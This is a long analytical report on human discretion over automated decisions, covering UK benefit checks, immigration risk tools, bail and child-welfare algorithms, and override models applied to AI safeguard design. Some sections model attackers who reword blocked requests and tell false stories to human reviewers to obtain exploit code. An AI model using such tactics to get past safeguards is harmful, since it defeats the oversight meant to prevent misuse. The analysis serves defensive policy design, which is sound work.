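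HMRC reversed its mistakes much faster than Michigan or the Netherlands did. Within two to four weeks it had brought back a simpler payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments, and let other claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The payroll check accounted for 38% of the claimants HMRC had cleared by April 2026. Dropping it was a serious mistake, but most of the eligible claimants would have lost their payments anyway, because HMRC suspended payments before making enquiries.

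That order was deliberate. An internal paper argued that suspensions would prompt people to get in touch, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. The paper also predicted that about 64% of cases would be ineligible. In a letter to Parliament, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), put the figure at 39% in July, with about 9,300 claimants ineligible and 14,400 eligible. Only 8% of the cases closed by the end of December were ineligible, because HMRC had cleared the easy cases first.

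Even the 39% is uncertain. HMRC ended the payments of people who did not reply, and some of them may have been eligible. But the National Audit Office thought phone confirmation had probably made the check easier to pass, so HMRC may have let some dishonest families keep their payments in its hurry to restore them to honest ones.

The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) announced a further inquiry and reported that the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who oversee HMRC, had called HMRC's approach cavalier. HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the payroll check and a month's notice before any suspension. Marks reported that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by late July. In almost half of the roughly 650 it had closed, the claimant was ineligible. He expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million first forecast.

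### A detention tool that could no longer recommend release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide since 2013. After an arrest, an officer entered details such as the person's criminal record, family ties and health. The software rated the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, then either recommended detention or release or left the choice to a supervisor. Officers could override the recommendation if a supervisor agreed.

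In 2017, after President Trump ordered wider use of detention, ICE altered the software so that it could no longer recommend release. Officers could still release people, but to release a low-risk person they now had to go beyond the software's advice instead of following it. Reuters reported the change in 2018.

The New York Civil Liberties Union obtained ICE's local records and found that between 2013 and mid-2017 the New York office released about 47% of people rated low risk, compared with about 3% over the next two years. The software probably doesn't explain all of this fall, because officers were also under orders to detain more people. In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a federal judge ordered the New York office to stop its near-blanket refusal to release people and to assess each person individually. The order applied only to that office.

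The dispute has since moved from the software to the law. In July 2025 ICE told its staff that people who had entered the country without inspection were not entitled to a bond hearing, at which an immigration judge can order release. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which sets rules for immigration judges, adopted the same interpretation in September. Many federal judges have rejected it, but others have accepted it. Where this interpretation applies, a favourable risk rating is of little use, because the immigration judge has no power to order release.

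### The Home Office tool and the cost of saying no

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which enforcement step officials should consider next for a person, such as preparing their removal from the country or changing how they report to the authorities. IPIC applies fixed rules to immigration records and doesn't use machine learning. The Home Office described it to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, as a way to save staff from searching for the next case to work on.

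Home Office caseworkers can accept or reject the tool's recommendation, and some versions also let them put it on hold. They must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. This account comes from *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a legal complaint by Privacy International, a campaign group that opposes the tool. However, the complaint relies on Home Office training manuals for this point, so the account is probably accurate for the versions those manuals cover. The manuals that carry a date are from 2023, and the Home Office may have changed the rule since.

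Suppose a caseworker has to get through 60 recommendations a day and has doubts about ten of them. Each rejection takes a few minutes to explain and gives a manager something to question, while an acceptance needs no explanation. The caseworker will probably reject the two or three that are plainly wrong and accept the rest. Requiring explanations only for rejections leaves the caseworker free to reject any recommendation, but it means they have to be more certain before they do.

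Several versions of the tool, including the one for removals, also give caseworkers longer to change their minds after rejecting its recommendation than after accepting it. Caseworkers therefore have more time to reconsider a lenient decision than a strict one.

The explanation rule also distorts the record, because officials give reasons for rejecting recommendations but not for accepting them. A Home Office evaluation noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous system. Privacy International sees this as a sign of rubber-stamping, but it could also mean that the tool suggested better cases. Without reasons for the acceptances, nobody can tell which. Even the reasons for rejections were not very informative, since staff chose the catch-all option "not listed" disproportionately often. A department has good reason to ask why an official rejected a recommendation, but acceptances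 deserve at least as much explanation, because a wrong one may put someone in detention.

A related Home Office tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, recommended whether people on immigration bail should keep a GPS ankle tag or switch to a handheld tracker. It calculated a "harm score" that fixed the minimum time on the tag, and caseworkers could not shorten it. The tool could not recommend ending tracking. A second official could send back a decision to remove the ankle tag but apparently not a decision to keep it. Over roughly three months of using the tool in every case, the Home Office carried out 1,768 reviews and ended monitoring in 0.9% of them. The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 because it lacked evidence that the tool saved effort. Privacy International disputes this, citing a letter from May 2024 that refers to an automated recommendation.

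Errors in these tools are hard to find because the people affected may not know that software was involved. Campaigners and lawyers pieced together how the tools worked from freedom-of-information requests, and the regulator allowed the Home Office to keep some details secret. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed on 18 August 2025, largely concerns whether the human review is meaningful. That remains the legal test under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

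### What fraud cases suggest for AI safeguards

The most useful evidence in these cases came from someone other than the person under suspicion. HMRC's payroll check worked because an employer had already filed the record for another purpose, and a claimant could not easily fake it. For a penetration tester, the equivalent would be confirmation from the bank that hired them. A longer questionnaire is a poor substitute, because honest people may struggle to find the documents it asks for and others may forge them.

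Reviewers also need to know why the system flagged a case. The Dutch authority hid its criteria from the staff who reviewed cases. Fraud agencies have a fair argument for hiding their criteria from the public, because cheats would adapt, and AI companies can make the same argument about their classifiers, but it doesn't apply to reviewers. A support agent who sees only "account banned for cyber abuse" can do little more than repeat the decision to the user.

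Even when there are real offenders, whether to act before checking depends on how much harm a delay would do. In 2026 a family with one child received £27.05 a week in child benefit, so a month's notice costs HMRC about £120 if the claimant turns out to be ineligible, and it can try to recover the money. A sudden suspension may do far more harm to an honest family on a low income. An AI provider cannot recover exploit code, so it has a stronger case for blocking a request for it before checking than HMRC had for stopping payments. The case is weaker for closing a whole account over a few ambiguous prompts.

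Failing to respond is also weak evidence of guilt. MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for a fraud finding, although many people had never seen it. A banned user who doesn't appeal may likewise have missed the email or expected only a form letter in reply.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A refused chatbot request is rarely as serious as lost income, let alone detention. The user can usually rephrase the question, go to another provider or do the work by hand. Someone in detention has no such alternatives, and a family denied child benefit cannot claim it from another government. The procedures that courts demand of governments, such as notice, reasons and a hearing, would be excessive for every blocked message, but they make more sense for a ban that deprives someone of their livelihood.

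The systems also differ in scale. HMRC investigated about 24,000 people, whereas Anthropic's classifiers check every request to its most capable public model. No provider could have a person review every block. Most of MiDAS's automated findings were wrong because of how Michigan built and ran it, so its error rate is not evidence of how often an AI classifier is wrong.

The largest difference is that people trying to misuse AI can retry. A benefit cheat usually has one identity and one claim, and the agency knows who they are. Someone who wants exploit code can open new accounts, reword the request and try a different reviewer each time. If only 1% of false stories deceive reviewers, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An error rate that a welfare office could tolerate might therefore be far too high for an AI provider, unless the provider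 can recognise that the 100 requests came from the same person.

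## Theories of when staff should have discretion

Much of the academic debate about discretion goes back to *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), a book about American teachers, police officers and welfare workers. Lipsky called public employees "street-level bureaucrats" if they deal directly with citizens and have considerable freedom in what they grant or impose. Their decisions, and the shortcuts they invent to get through the work, "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, if a city bans loitering but its police arrest some loiterers and ignore others, the officers' habits become the policy people live under.

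### Why frontline discretion survives

Lipsky thought that nobody could remove most of this discretion. Some work is too complicated for instructions, and a police officer cannot carry a manual that covers every hostile encounter. Other work requires a response to the particular person. People want judges to sentence consistently, but they also want them to notice unusual circumstances. Lipsky's third reason was that discretion raises workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker.

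Writing more rules does not necessarily reduce staff discretion. Lipsky described welfare regulations so long, contradictory and changeable that staff could enforce only some of them and had to choose which.

Lipsky describes how doctors in American veterans' hospitals got round a restriction on treating outpatients. The hospitals could treat outpatients only if they were about to be admitted and needed something first, such as a blood test before surgery. Doctors used this exception for many patients whom they probably never expected to admit. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient care, one of them took 148 people into the new programme in five months. Its list of patients supposedly awaiting admission fell from 122 to 73, and 51 patients moved straight from the old list to the new programme.

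In 1968, Boston's housing authority adopted a rule to integrate its projects racially. Staff could offer applicants homes only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Many employees disliked the rule and wanted to protect their traditional clients, especially elderly, poor white people. The doctors' discretion had led to sensible treatment for patients, but here staff used it to defeat integration. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other applicants' files went missing. Managers of some buildings failed to report vacancies.

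Lipsky both defended and criticised frontline staff. He argued that heavy caseloads prevent them from giving the individual attention that is supposed to justify their discretion, so they sort people into types and, at worst, stereotype and play favourites. Reformers respond by restricting discretion to make decisions more impartial, then restore it when the results seem heartless.

### How automation moves discretion

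In the Netherlands, officials who awarded student grants once knew many of the applicants personally. The head of the department saw one student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. Officials also gave a young woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traced what happened when computers took over this work.

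At first the computers stored records and printed letters. By the early 1980s they were proposing decisions, and officials did little more than press a button to accept them. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in students' forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the case only if the student objected. Later, students entered the data themselves, so the agency no longer needed staff to type it. Bovens and Zouridis call the middle stage a screen-level bureaucracy and the last a system-level bureaucracy.

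The agency still had to interpret the law, but its system designers and legal staff now did so in advance by choosing definitions, settling vague terms and turning the law into steps a computer could follow. An administrative court later rejected the way they had programmed the rules on travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that the designers had become the new street-level bureaucrats. A designer who misreads a rule may never meet the people it covers, yet the mistake harms all of them rather than only one caseworker's clients.

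Discretion moves in this way because rules leave questions that somebody has to answer before applying them to a real person. If a caseworker may not decide what "needs help with washing" means, a designer can decide beforehand, the person entering the data can do so quietly, or an appeals officer can do so afterwards. Similarly, a support agent may have no say over an AI safeguard's block, but other employees wrote the policy, chose the classifier's training examples and set how cautious it should be. Anthropic exercised discretion on behalf of every user when it gave Fable 5 a wide safety margin.

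Designers also influence which decisions staff still make. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the country's 11 million annual tax returns. Officials handled the rest, but at the tax authority the software selected those cases using its own fraud rules, so officials had no occasion to correct a return it had passed. Both systems were so old and so often patched that even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the surrounding software.

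Some researchers think this account exaggerates how much discretion moves. *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government* (Buffat, 2015) contrasts a "curtailment thesis", that technology reduces or removes frontline workers' discretion, with an "enablement thesis", which emphasises what it offers them. Zouridis and colleagues cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that operational staff kept much of their room for interpretation, which computers only concealed. Zouridis and colleagues also accept that ministers and senior managers must still approve what the designers propose. Both patterns seem to occur, since Dutch grant officials lost their discretion to designers, while the Ontario caseworkers who altered their entries kept theirs and hid it.

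Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large agencies that process thousands of routine cases under detailed laws. Such laws often consist of if/then rules that programmers can easily copy into software. But no if/then rule can establish whether a stranger who asks for exploit code is honest.

### Rules against judgement

The best-known argument for rules is equal treatment. Unlike an official, a computer cannot look out of the window to see who came by car and treat them worse for it. Critics reply that a rule treats people equally only in the respects it measures. Under the system of traffic fines that the Netherlands introduced in 1990, everyone who exceeded the limit by the same amount paid the same fine. Prosecutors could previously reduce a fine if a driver proved that a road sign had been missing, but the new law did not allow it. Bovens and Zouridis call this arbitrary too,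 because of rigidity rather than bias. The criticism is fair, but it only supports letting people raise relevant facts.

Rules also let people plan. A security firm would rather build its service around a published list of permitted work than depend on which support agent reads its request. In *Can Robots Understand Welfare?*, Considine, McGann and colleagues (2022) note that a single employment programme run by human advisers can turn into many different ones, depending on the client and the adviser. But a rule is predictable only if people can find out what it is, and AI companies have good reason to keep parts of their classifiers secret. Predictability is therefore a good argument for clear rules about who qualifies for an exemption, but a weaker one for leaving every block in place.

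Another advantage of denying staff discretion is that nobody gains by begging, threatening or bribing a clerk who cannot grant exceptions. However, people may pressure whoever can change the rule, such as a designer or an executive. A company can watch a few powerful people more easily than hundreds of staff, but if one of those few gives in, the concession may apply to everyone.

The main argument for letting staff use judgement is that the people who write rules cannot foresee every case. Suppose a provider bans accounts that upload large lists of stolen passwords, and a bank's fraud team uploads a leaked list of its customers' passwords to warn them. The rule bans the team's account, though the person who wrote it would never have wanted that.

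Those who favour rules can reply that careful judgement is rare in practice. Staff with hundreds of cases rarely have time to spot the unusual one, and if they are allowed to make exceptions, they can call any case exceptional. Current classifiers, made from language models, also handle unforeseen wording much better than a Dutch decision tree did in 1986, so they may need less human correction. But even a better classifier cannot supply facts that are missing from the text, so staff add the most when they can find those facts.

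Bovens and Zouridis suggest hardship clauses as a compromise, which let people point out circumstances the rule did not foresee or results that are plainly unjust. These clauses restore a little discretion, and someone still has to apply them. They also cite evidence that decisions were legally sounder when software fully supported them, and that most errors occurred when its support was incomplete and officials relied on it too much. A half-automated office may therefore be worse than one that is fully automated or not automated at all.

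### Formal and real authority

Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, and a company can give someone the first without much of the second. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) argue that real authority depends on who has the information. A boss who knows little about a proposal will usually approve it if the subordinate knows more and wants roughly the same things.

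In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss succeeds, the boss picks. If only the subordinate succeeds, the boss approves the subordinate's choice, which gives the boss a fraction α of the benefit B of the ideal project. The boss can therefore expect a benefit of

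E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B,

minus the cost of the boss's own effort. The closer α is to 1, the more nearly the two agree about what is best.

Suppose a safety manager must approve every release of a blocked request but has time to understand only 10% of the cases, while the specialists who prepare them understand 60%. If the manager's chance of understanding a case is independent of the specialists', the manager decides 10% of the cases in practice and the specialists decide 54% (0.9 × 0.6), although the manager has formal authority over all of them. In the other 36%, nobody knows enough to recommend anything, so the block stays.

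Aghion and Tirole show that a boss who gives up formal authority loses some control but gets more initiative from subordinates, who investigate more carefully if they know the boss cannot overrule them. Overload and urgency have a similar effect even when the boss keeps the formal right to decide, because the boss has no time to investigate. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that an employer may reasonably keep some decisions with staff even when an AI system is more accurate, since staff who no longer decide have less reason to develop their judgement.

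The condition about shared aims matters for AI safeguards. A reviewer who knows only what the user has written depends on the user much as an overloaded boss depends on a subordinate. If the reviewer approves whatever sounds plausible, the user gains real authority over the safeguard. Approving a better-informed person's proposal makes sense when that person shares the company's aims, but an attacker does not share them.

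*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that a person's approval is meaningful only if they can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and have real power to override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise the approval is a formality, and the person may take the blame for a result they could not control. HMRC's temporary staff were close to this position when they suspended child benefit without seeing payroll records.

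### A limited budget of overrides

A company might let staff override decisions but limit how often they do it. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models such a limit. A caseworker has a fixed number of overrides for a fixed number of decisions. In each decision, two households need one resource, and the standing rule gives it to the worse-off household. When the other household would benefit more, the caseworker can use an override to give it the resource, or save the override for a later case.

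The best strategy is to override only when the gain today is at least as large as the value of keeping the override. Write V(t, k) for the total welfare the caseworker can expect with t decisions left and k overrides in hand. The gain today must then be at least

V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1),

which is how much better the remaining decisions would go with one more override available. With two decisions left and one override, this threshold is simply the average gain the caseworker can expect from the last case.

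When a caseworker should use an override depends on how the possible gains are distributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an override would gain nothing in half of all cases and either 4 or 6 points in the rest, with equal probability. The average gain is 2.5, so the caseworker should use the override on the first case where it does any good. Now suppose that half the cases offer nothing, 45% offer 1 point and 5% offer 100. The average is 5.45, so the caseworker should pass up a gain of 1 and save the override in the hope of gaining 100.

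Multiplying all the gains by a thousand changes neither answer, because it raises the value of waiting by the same factor. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that how often the ideal caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on their overall size. The caseworker should be patient when a few cases offer very large gains and override more routinely when the gains are all similar.

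The researchers compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers had no algorithm to override, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree to predict the usual placement from 34 facts about each household and counted every departure from its prediction as an override.

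Staff adjusted to the space available. When the tree predicted housing, the odds that caseworkers moved someone down to a shelter were about 5% lower for each extra household that had left transitional housing in the previous week, and about 3% higher for each extra departure from a shelter. Departures from housing also seemed to make staff readier to move people up into it, but that result was weaker. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Overrides were less common in November, December and June than in October, when the federal fiscal year begins.

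This is modest support for the model, because caseworkers who had never thought about saving overrides would also use housing more freely when it had room. The Monday peak is consistent with caseworkers using up a weekly allowance of overrides early, but Pokharel and colleagues point out that harder cases may wait over the weekend. The records don't show a limit on overrides or measure how much each one helped. Some of the "overrides" may also be cases in which the decision tree was wrong about what caseworkers normally did.

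The theory is still useful for designing a limit. If an AI provider gave each support agent ten overrides a month, the agents should save most of them for the few users whose jobs depend on access. The limit would also cap how many mistakes a deceived agent could make. But a user with an excellent case could be refused because the agent had already used all ten.

The model's more serious limitation for this purpose is that its overrides never do harm. At worst, the caseworker wastes one that would have been more useful later. An AI provider also has to consider the harm that could follow when staff release something to the wrong person.

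### A break-even rule for releasing blocked requests

Whether a provider should let staff release blocked requests depends on five quantities:

- p is the share of the reviewed blocks that are misuse.
- a is the chance that a reviewer releases a legitimate request.
- b is the chance that a reviewer releases misuse.
- c is the cost of leaving one legitimate request blocked.
- H is the harm from releasing one case of misuse.

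For the average reviewed block, overrides save (1 − p)·a·c by helping legitimate users and cost p·b·H by helping attackers. They do more good than harm when

(1 − p)·a·c > p·b·H.

Suppose that 2% of the blocked requests that staff review are misuse, and that staff release 80% of the legitimate requests and 10% of the misuse. In 1,000 reviews, they release 784 legitimate requests and 2 cases of misuse. Overrides are then worthwhile if one case of misuse does less harm than 392 wrongful blocks.

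Now suppose that attackers learn about the reviews and prepare better stories. Misuse rises to 10% of the reviewed blocks, and staff release 30% of it. In 1,000 reviews, they release 720 legitimate requests, nearly as many as before, but also 30 cases of misuse. The limit on H falls from 392 to 24. Most users would not notice that the service had become far more dangerous.

Dividing both sides by p·b·c shows where the fall comes from:

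H/c < [(1 − p)/p] × (a/b).

The first factor is the number of legitimate requests for each case of misuse, which falls from 49 to 9. The second is how many times more likely reviewers are to release a legitimate request than misuse, which falls from 8 to about 2.7. Either change alone would lower the limit, and their effects multiply. The formula also suggests that a provider should concentrate on reducing the misuse that reviewers release. In the first example, releasing every legitimate request instead of 80% would raise the limit only from 392 to 490, while halving the misuse released would double it to 784.

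A similar calculation applies to a single request. If a reviewer thinks the chance of misuse is q, releasing the request is worthwhile only when q is below c/(c + H). If H is 200 and c is 1, the reviewer must be more than 99.5% sure that the request is legitimate. A plausible explanation rarely justifies that much confidence, though direct confirmation from the tester's client might.

### Why authority should vary with severity

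The table applies both sets of numbers to three invented levels of harm. Each figure is the net benefit of 1,000 reviews, measured in wrongful blocks avoided.

| Harm from one released misuse (H) | Little deception (p = 2%, b = 10%) | More deception (p = 10%, b = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +774 | +570 |
| 200 | +384 | −5,280 |
| 10,000 | −19,216 | −299,280 |

Support agents can safely have override authority when a mistake would do little harm, such as letting through a few spam messages, even if people often deceive them. Sending these cases to specialists would waste the specialists' time and keep honest users waiting.

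At the middle level, override power is useful in the hands of specialists, though it is dangerous with support agents. Suppose specialists contact the user's employer and release only 1% of the misuse. Their checks also put off some honest users, so they release only half of the legitimate requests. Even if 10% of requests were misuse, specialists reviewing 1,000 requests would release 450 legitimate ones and one case of misuse, for a net benefit of 250.

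At the highest level, even the specialists are not accurate enough. For the benefits of their releases to match the harms, they could release no more than about one in 2,200 cases of misuse, and a provider would need thousands of realistic tests to demonstrate this accuracy. The provider could reasonably forbid individual releases at this level and look for a safer way to serve the few people with a legitimate need.

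*Human-controllable AI* (2025) also bases authority on risk, but it sets how much an AI system may decide alone, starting with full autonomy for routine work such as data entry. The break-even rule covers only the power to release an answer, not the power to block one, so it supports a narrower conclusion than the common view that humans should have the final say when the stakes are highest.

Wrongful blocks also vary in severity. If losing an account does 20 times as much harm as losing one answer, reviewers can accept 20 times as much risk to restore the account. But a restored account can make many requests, so H is probably higher too.

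The rule leaves out several things a provider would need to consider. The benefit has to exceed the expected harm plus the cost of staff time for the review. Overrides also bring a benefit if they lead the provider to fix faults in its classifier. H should count only the harm the release adds, which is less if the attacker could easily get the same answer elsewhere.

The numbers are also hard to measure. Most successful deceptions go unnoticed, so a provider will tend to underestimate b. An unpublicized trial will underestimate p as well, because attackers don't yet know that reviewers can release requests. Retries raise p further, since each attempt adds a case of misuse to the queue. An average value of H can also obscure a small chance of catastrophe, so a company that relied on it might consider its overrides successful until a catastrophe occurred.

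The total benefit also doesn't show who receives it. If reviewers release 80% of legitimate requests, 20% remain blocked. If most of those come from independent researchers who have no employer to vouch for them, these honest users may get almost none of the benefit, even when the total is large.

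## What records show when staff can override

The break-even rule requires an estimate of how well staff can tell a machine's mistakes from its correct decisions. Researchers have studied records of decisions by child welfare workers and judges in the United States, who have for years received algorithmic recommendations that they can override. Child welfare screeners in one Pennsylvania county often noticed when the software was wrong, but most bail judges in one large city did worse when they overrode the algorithm than they would have by following it.

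### Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate the family. Since August 2016 they have used software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It estimates from county records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health how likely each child is to be removed from home or reported again, and converts the estimates into a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees the highest score for any child on the call. Screeners may disregard it, but if the score for removal is 18 or more, they need a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

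*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares what screeners did with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated high risk. The researchers had already published one version of this comparison when county officials told them that some of the children's identification numbers were unreliable and gave them better data, so they reran the whole analysis.

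| | First analysis | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the sample | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| Tool alone: Black and white children investigated | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Screeners using the tool: Black and white children investigated | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Racial gap, tool alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Racial gap, screeners using the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
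| Accuracy, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, screeners using the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The finding about race still held after the correction, but the one about accuracy reversed. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show whether the tool or the staff were more accurate.

If the county had followed the tool alone, it would have investigated more children of both races, which might explain part of the tool's larger gap but probably not all of it. If the county had investigated only the children in the tool's top category, about a quarter of the total, the gap would still have been 11.7 points.

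A narrower gap also does not prove that decisions improved. Screeners may have spared Black families needless investigations or left some Black children in danger. It is hard to tell which from later events, because an investigation can itself lead to a child's removal. The gap can also narrow without staff overruling the software. In a field experiment on another child protection tool, *Better Together?* (2025) found that showing staff the algorithm's output reduced investigations of low-risk Black children.

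A fault in the Allegheny tool allowed a more direct test. For some families, the database wrongly returned zeros for facts about their history, so screeners saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 calls and compared the score on the screen with the one the tool should have shown.

Screeners were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The findings mostly supported their decisions. The county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

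Screeners were not as good at spotting scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly put a case in the category that needed a supervisor's approval to close, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all cases in that category. Some of those investigations would have happened anyway, since screeners investigated about 45% of calls overall.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well partly because they could still see the correct history in the county's records and had learned the job before the tool arrived. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The study also uses the corrected score as the right answer, although that score is only a prediction, and most of the errors were small. A two-year study of caseworkers at a child welfare agency was less encouraging. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, found that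 faulty tools made frontline decisions inconsistent and left caseworkers with extra work to repair the damage.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a bail judge releases 100 people whom an algorithm would have detained. The court can then see how many miss a court date or commit a crime. If the judge instead detains 100 people whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns how many would have done so. This is called the selection problem, because the judge's decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. Researchers cannot simply assume that detained people resemble released people with the same record, because the judge may have noticed something that the record omits.

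Lenders have the same difficulty, since they see repayments only from people they approved. An AI provider is worse off, because it may not see the outcomes of even the requests it releases.

Researchers can fill in the missing outcomes with an assumption. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes how Stevenson and Doleac did this for a sentencing tool in Virginia. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same risk score. Under this assumption, following the tool consistently would have sent fewer people to prison but slightly increased reoffending. If judges imprisoned some people for good reasons that the score missed, the true increase in reoffending would be larger.

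Researchers can also avoid the selection problem by studying only questions that can be answered without knowing outcomes, such as whether staff treat racial groups differently. The Allegheny comparison of investigation rates takes this approach, but it cannot show which decisions were right.

### Bail judges who departed from the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) handles missing outcomes better. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime before trial. An algorithm rated both risks from 1 to 6 and recommended detaining defendants with the highest score for new crime, who made up roughly 16% of the total. Judges could override it for any reason.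 They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

The court's rota assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so they faced similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a particular risk score, so their cases show how almost all of that group behaved. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate that share for the whole group, including people most judges would have detained. They repeated this at different risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at any release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges did not look worse merely for being lenient.

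About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10%, or roughly six judges, did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points.

The researchers also estimated that 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. The algorithm itself did only slightly better than releasing everyone. If the court had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have missed court or been rearrested, compared with 13.8% if it had released only the people the algorithm recommended. Among the people judges actually released, it was 15.9%.

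These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, and the share of judges who did worse than chance could plausibly be from about 41% to 97%. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more certain. That share was 91% when the researchers weighted offences by their cost to society.

These results depend on judges being randomly assigned and on the line being extended correctly. Without extending the line, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume the best or the worst about everyone in detention.

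The judges' working conditions also gave them little chance to improve on the software. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings tended to last less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked questions. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, had the call itself and hundreds of pieces of information about the family.

### Race and judges' departures from recommendations

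Human discretion narrowed a racial gap in Allegheny but widened one in Kentucky, where a bail reform made the outcome suggested by a risk score the default and let judges depart from it. The economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to impose conditions harsher than the default on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants, as summarised in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026).

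This was only part of the cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that Albright also found that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Suppose every judge treats Black and white defendants identically, but judges in one county nearly always accept recommendations to release and judges in another often reject them. If more Black defendants live in the second county, they will spend more time in jail than white defendants with the same scores. An audit that checked each judge separately for bias would miss this.

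According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges in Virginia departed from the sentencing tool in favour of people who were young, married or employed, but gave Black defendants longer sentences. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more often, but a judge may reasonably be lenient if they think young people are less to blame. A departure that makes reoffending more likely may still serve an aim of sentencing other than preventing crime. The longer sentences for Black defendants are harder to justify this way, though judges may have had information that the researchers did not.

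Angelova and colleagues checked whether judges in the city they studied were trading accuracy for racial fairness, and found that they mostly were not. About a third of the judges produced a smaller racial gap than the algorithm among defendants who posed the same risk, and more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

### Employers, doctors and lenders

Evidence from other occupations is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who frequently overrode a recommendation made worse hires overall. They also cite research on patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which most of the doctors' departures from medical guidelines had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Perhaps doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit,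 and are more willing to act on that knowledge when they or their families bear the consequences.

Lenders' overrides are harder to assess because banks monitor them internally, and there seems to be little public evidence on whether they improve decisions. The best available argument, in *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), concerns a lender that withholds the software's prediction when it is too uncertain and lets a loan officer decide unaided. Predictions are often less certain for groups that appear less in past lending data, so applicants from these groups would wait longer and depend more on which officer they got, even if they were as creditworthy as everyone else. The researchers argue that this could be unlawful discrimination in the UK, and that showing the officer the prediction with a warning would be legally safer.

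The lender is hypothetical, so the argument doesn't measure the risk. An AI provider could run the same risk if it sent only its classifier's least certain blocks to human reviewers. Users who write in languages rare in the classifier's training data might then depend on individual reviewers much more than English speakers do.

### Asylum judges in the same court

US immigration judges decide asylum claims without an algorithm's recommendation, so their records show how much people can differ when using their own judgement. TRAC (2025), a research project that compiles court records, found the widest range in San Francisco, where one judge granted 4.8% of claims and another 97.1% over the six years to August 2025.

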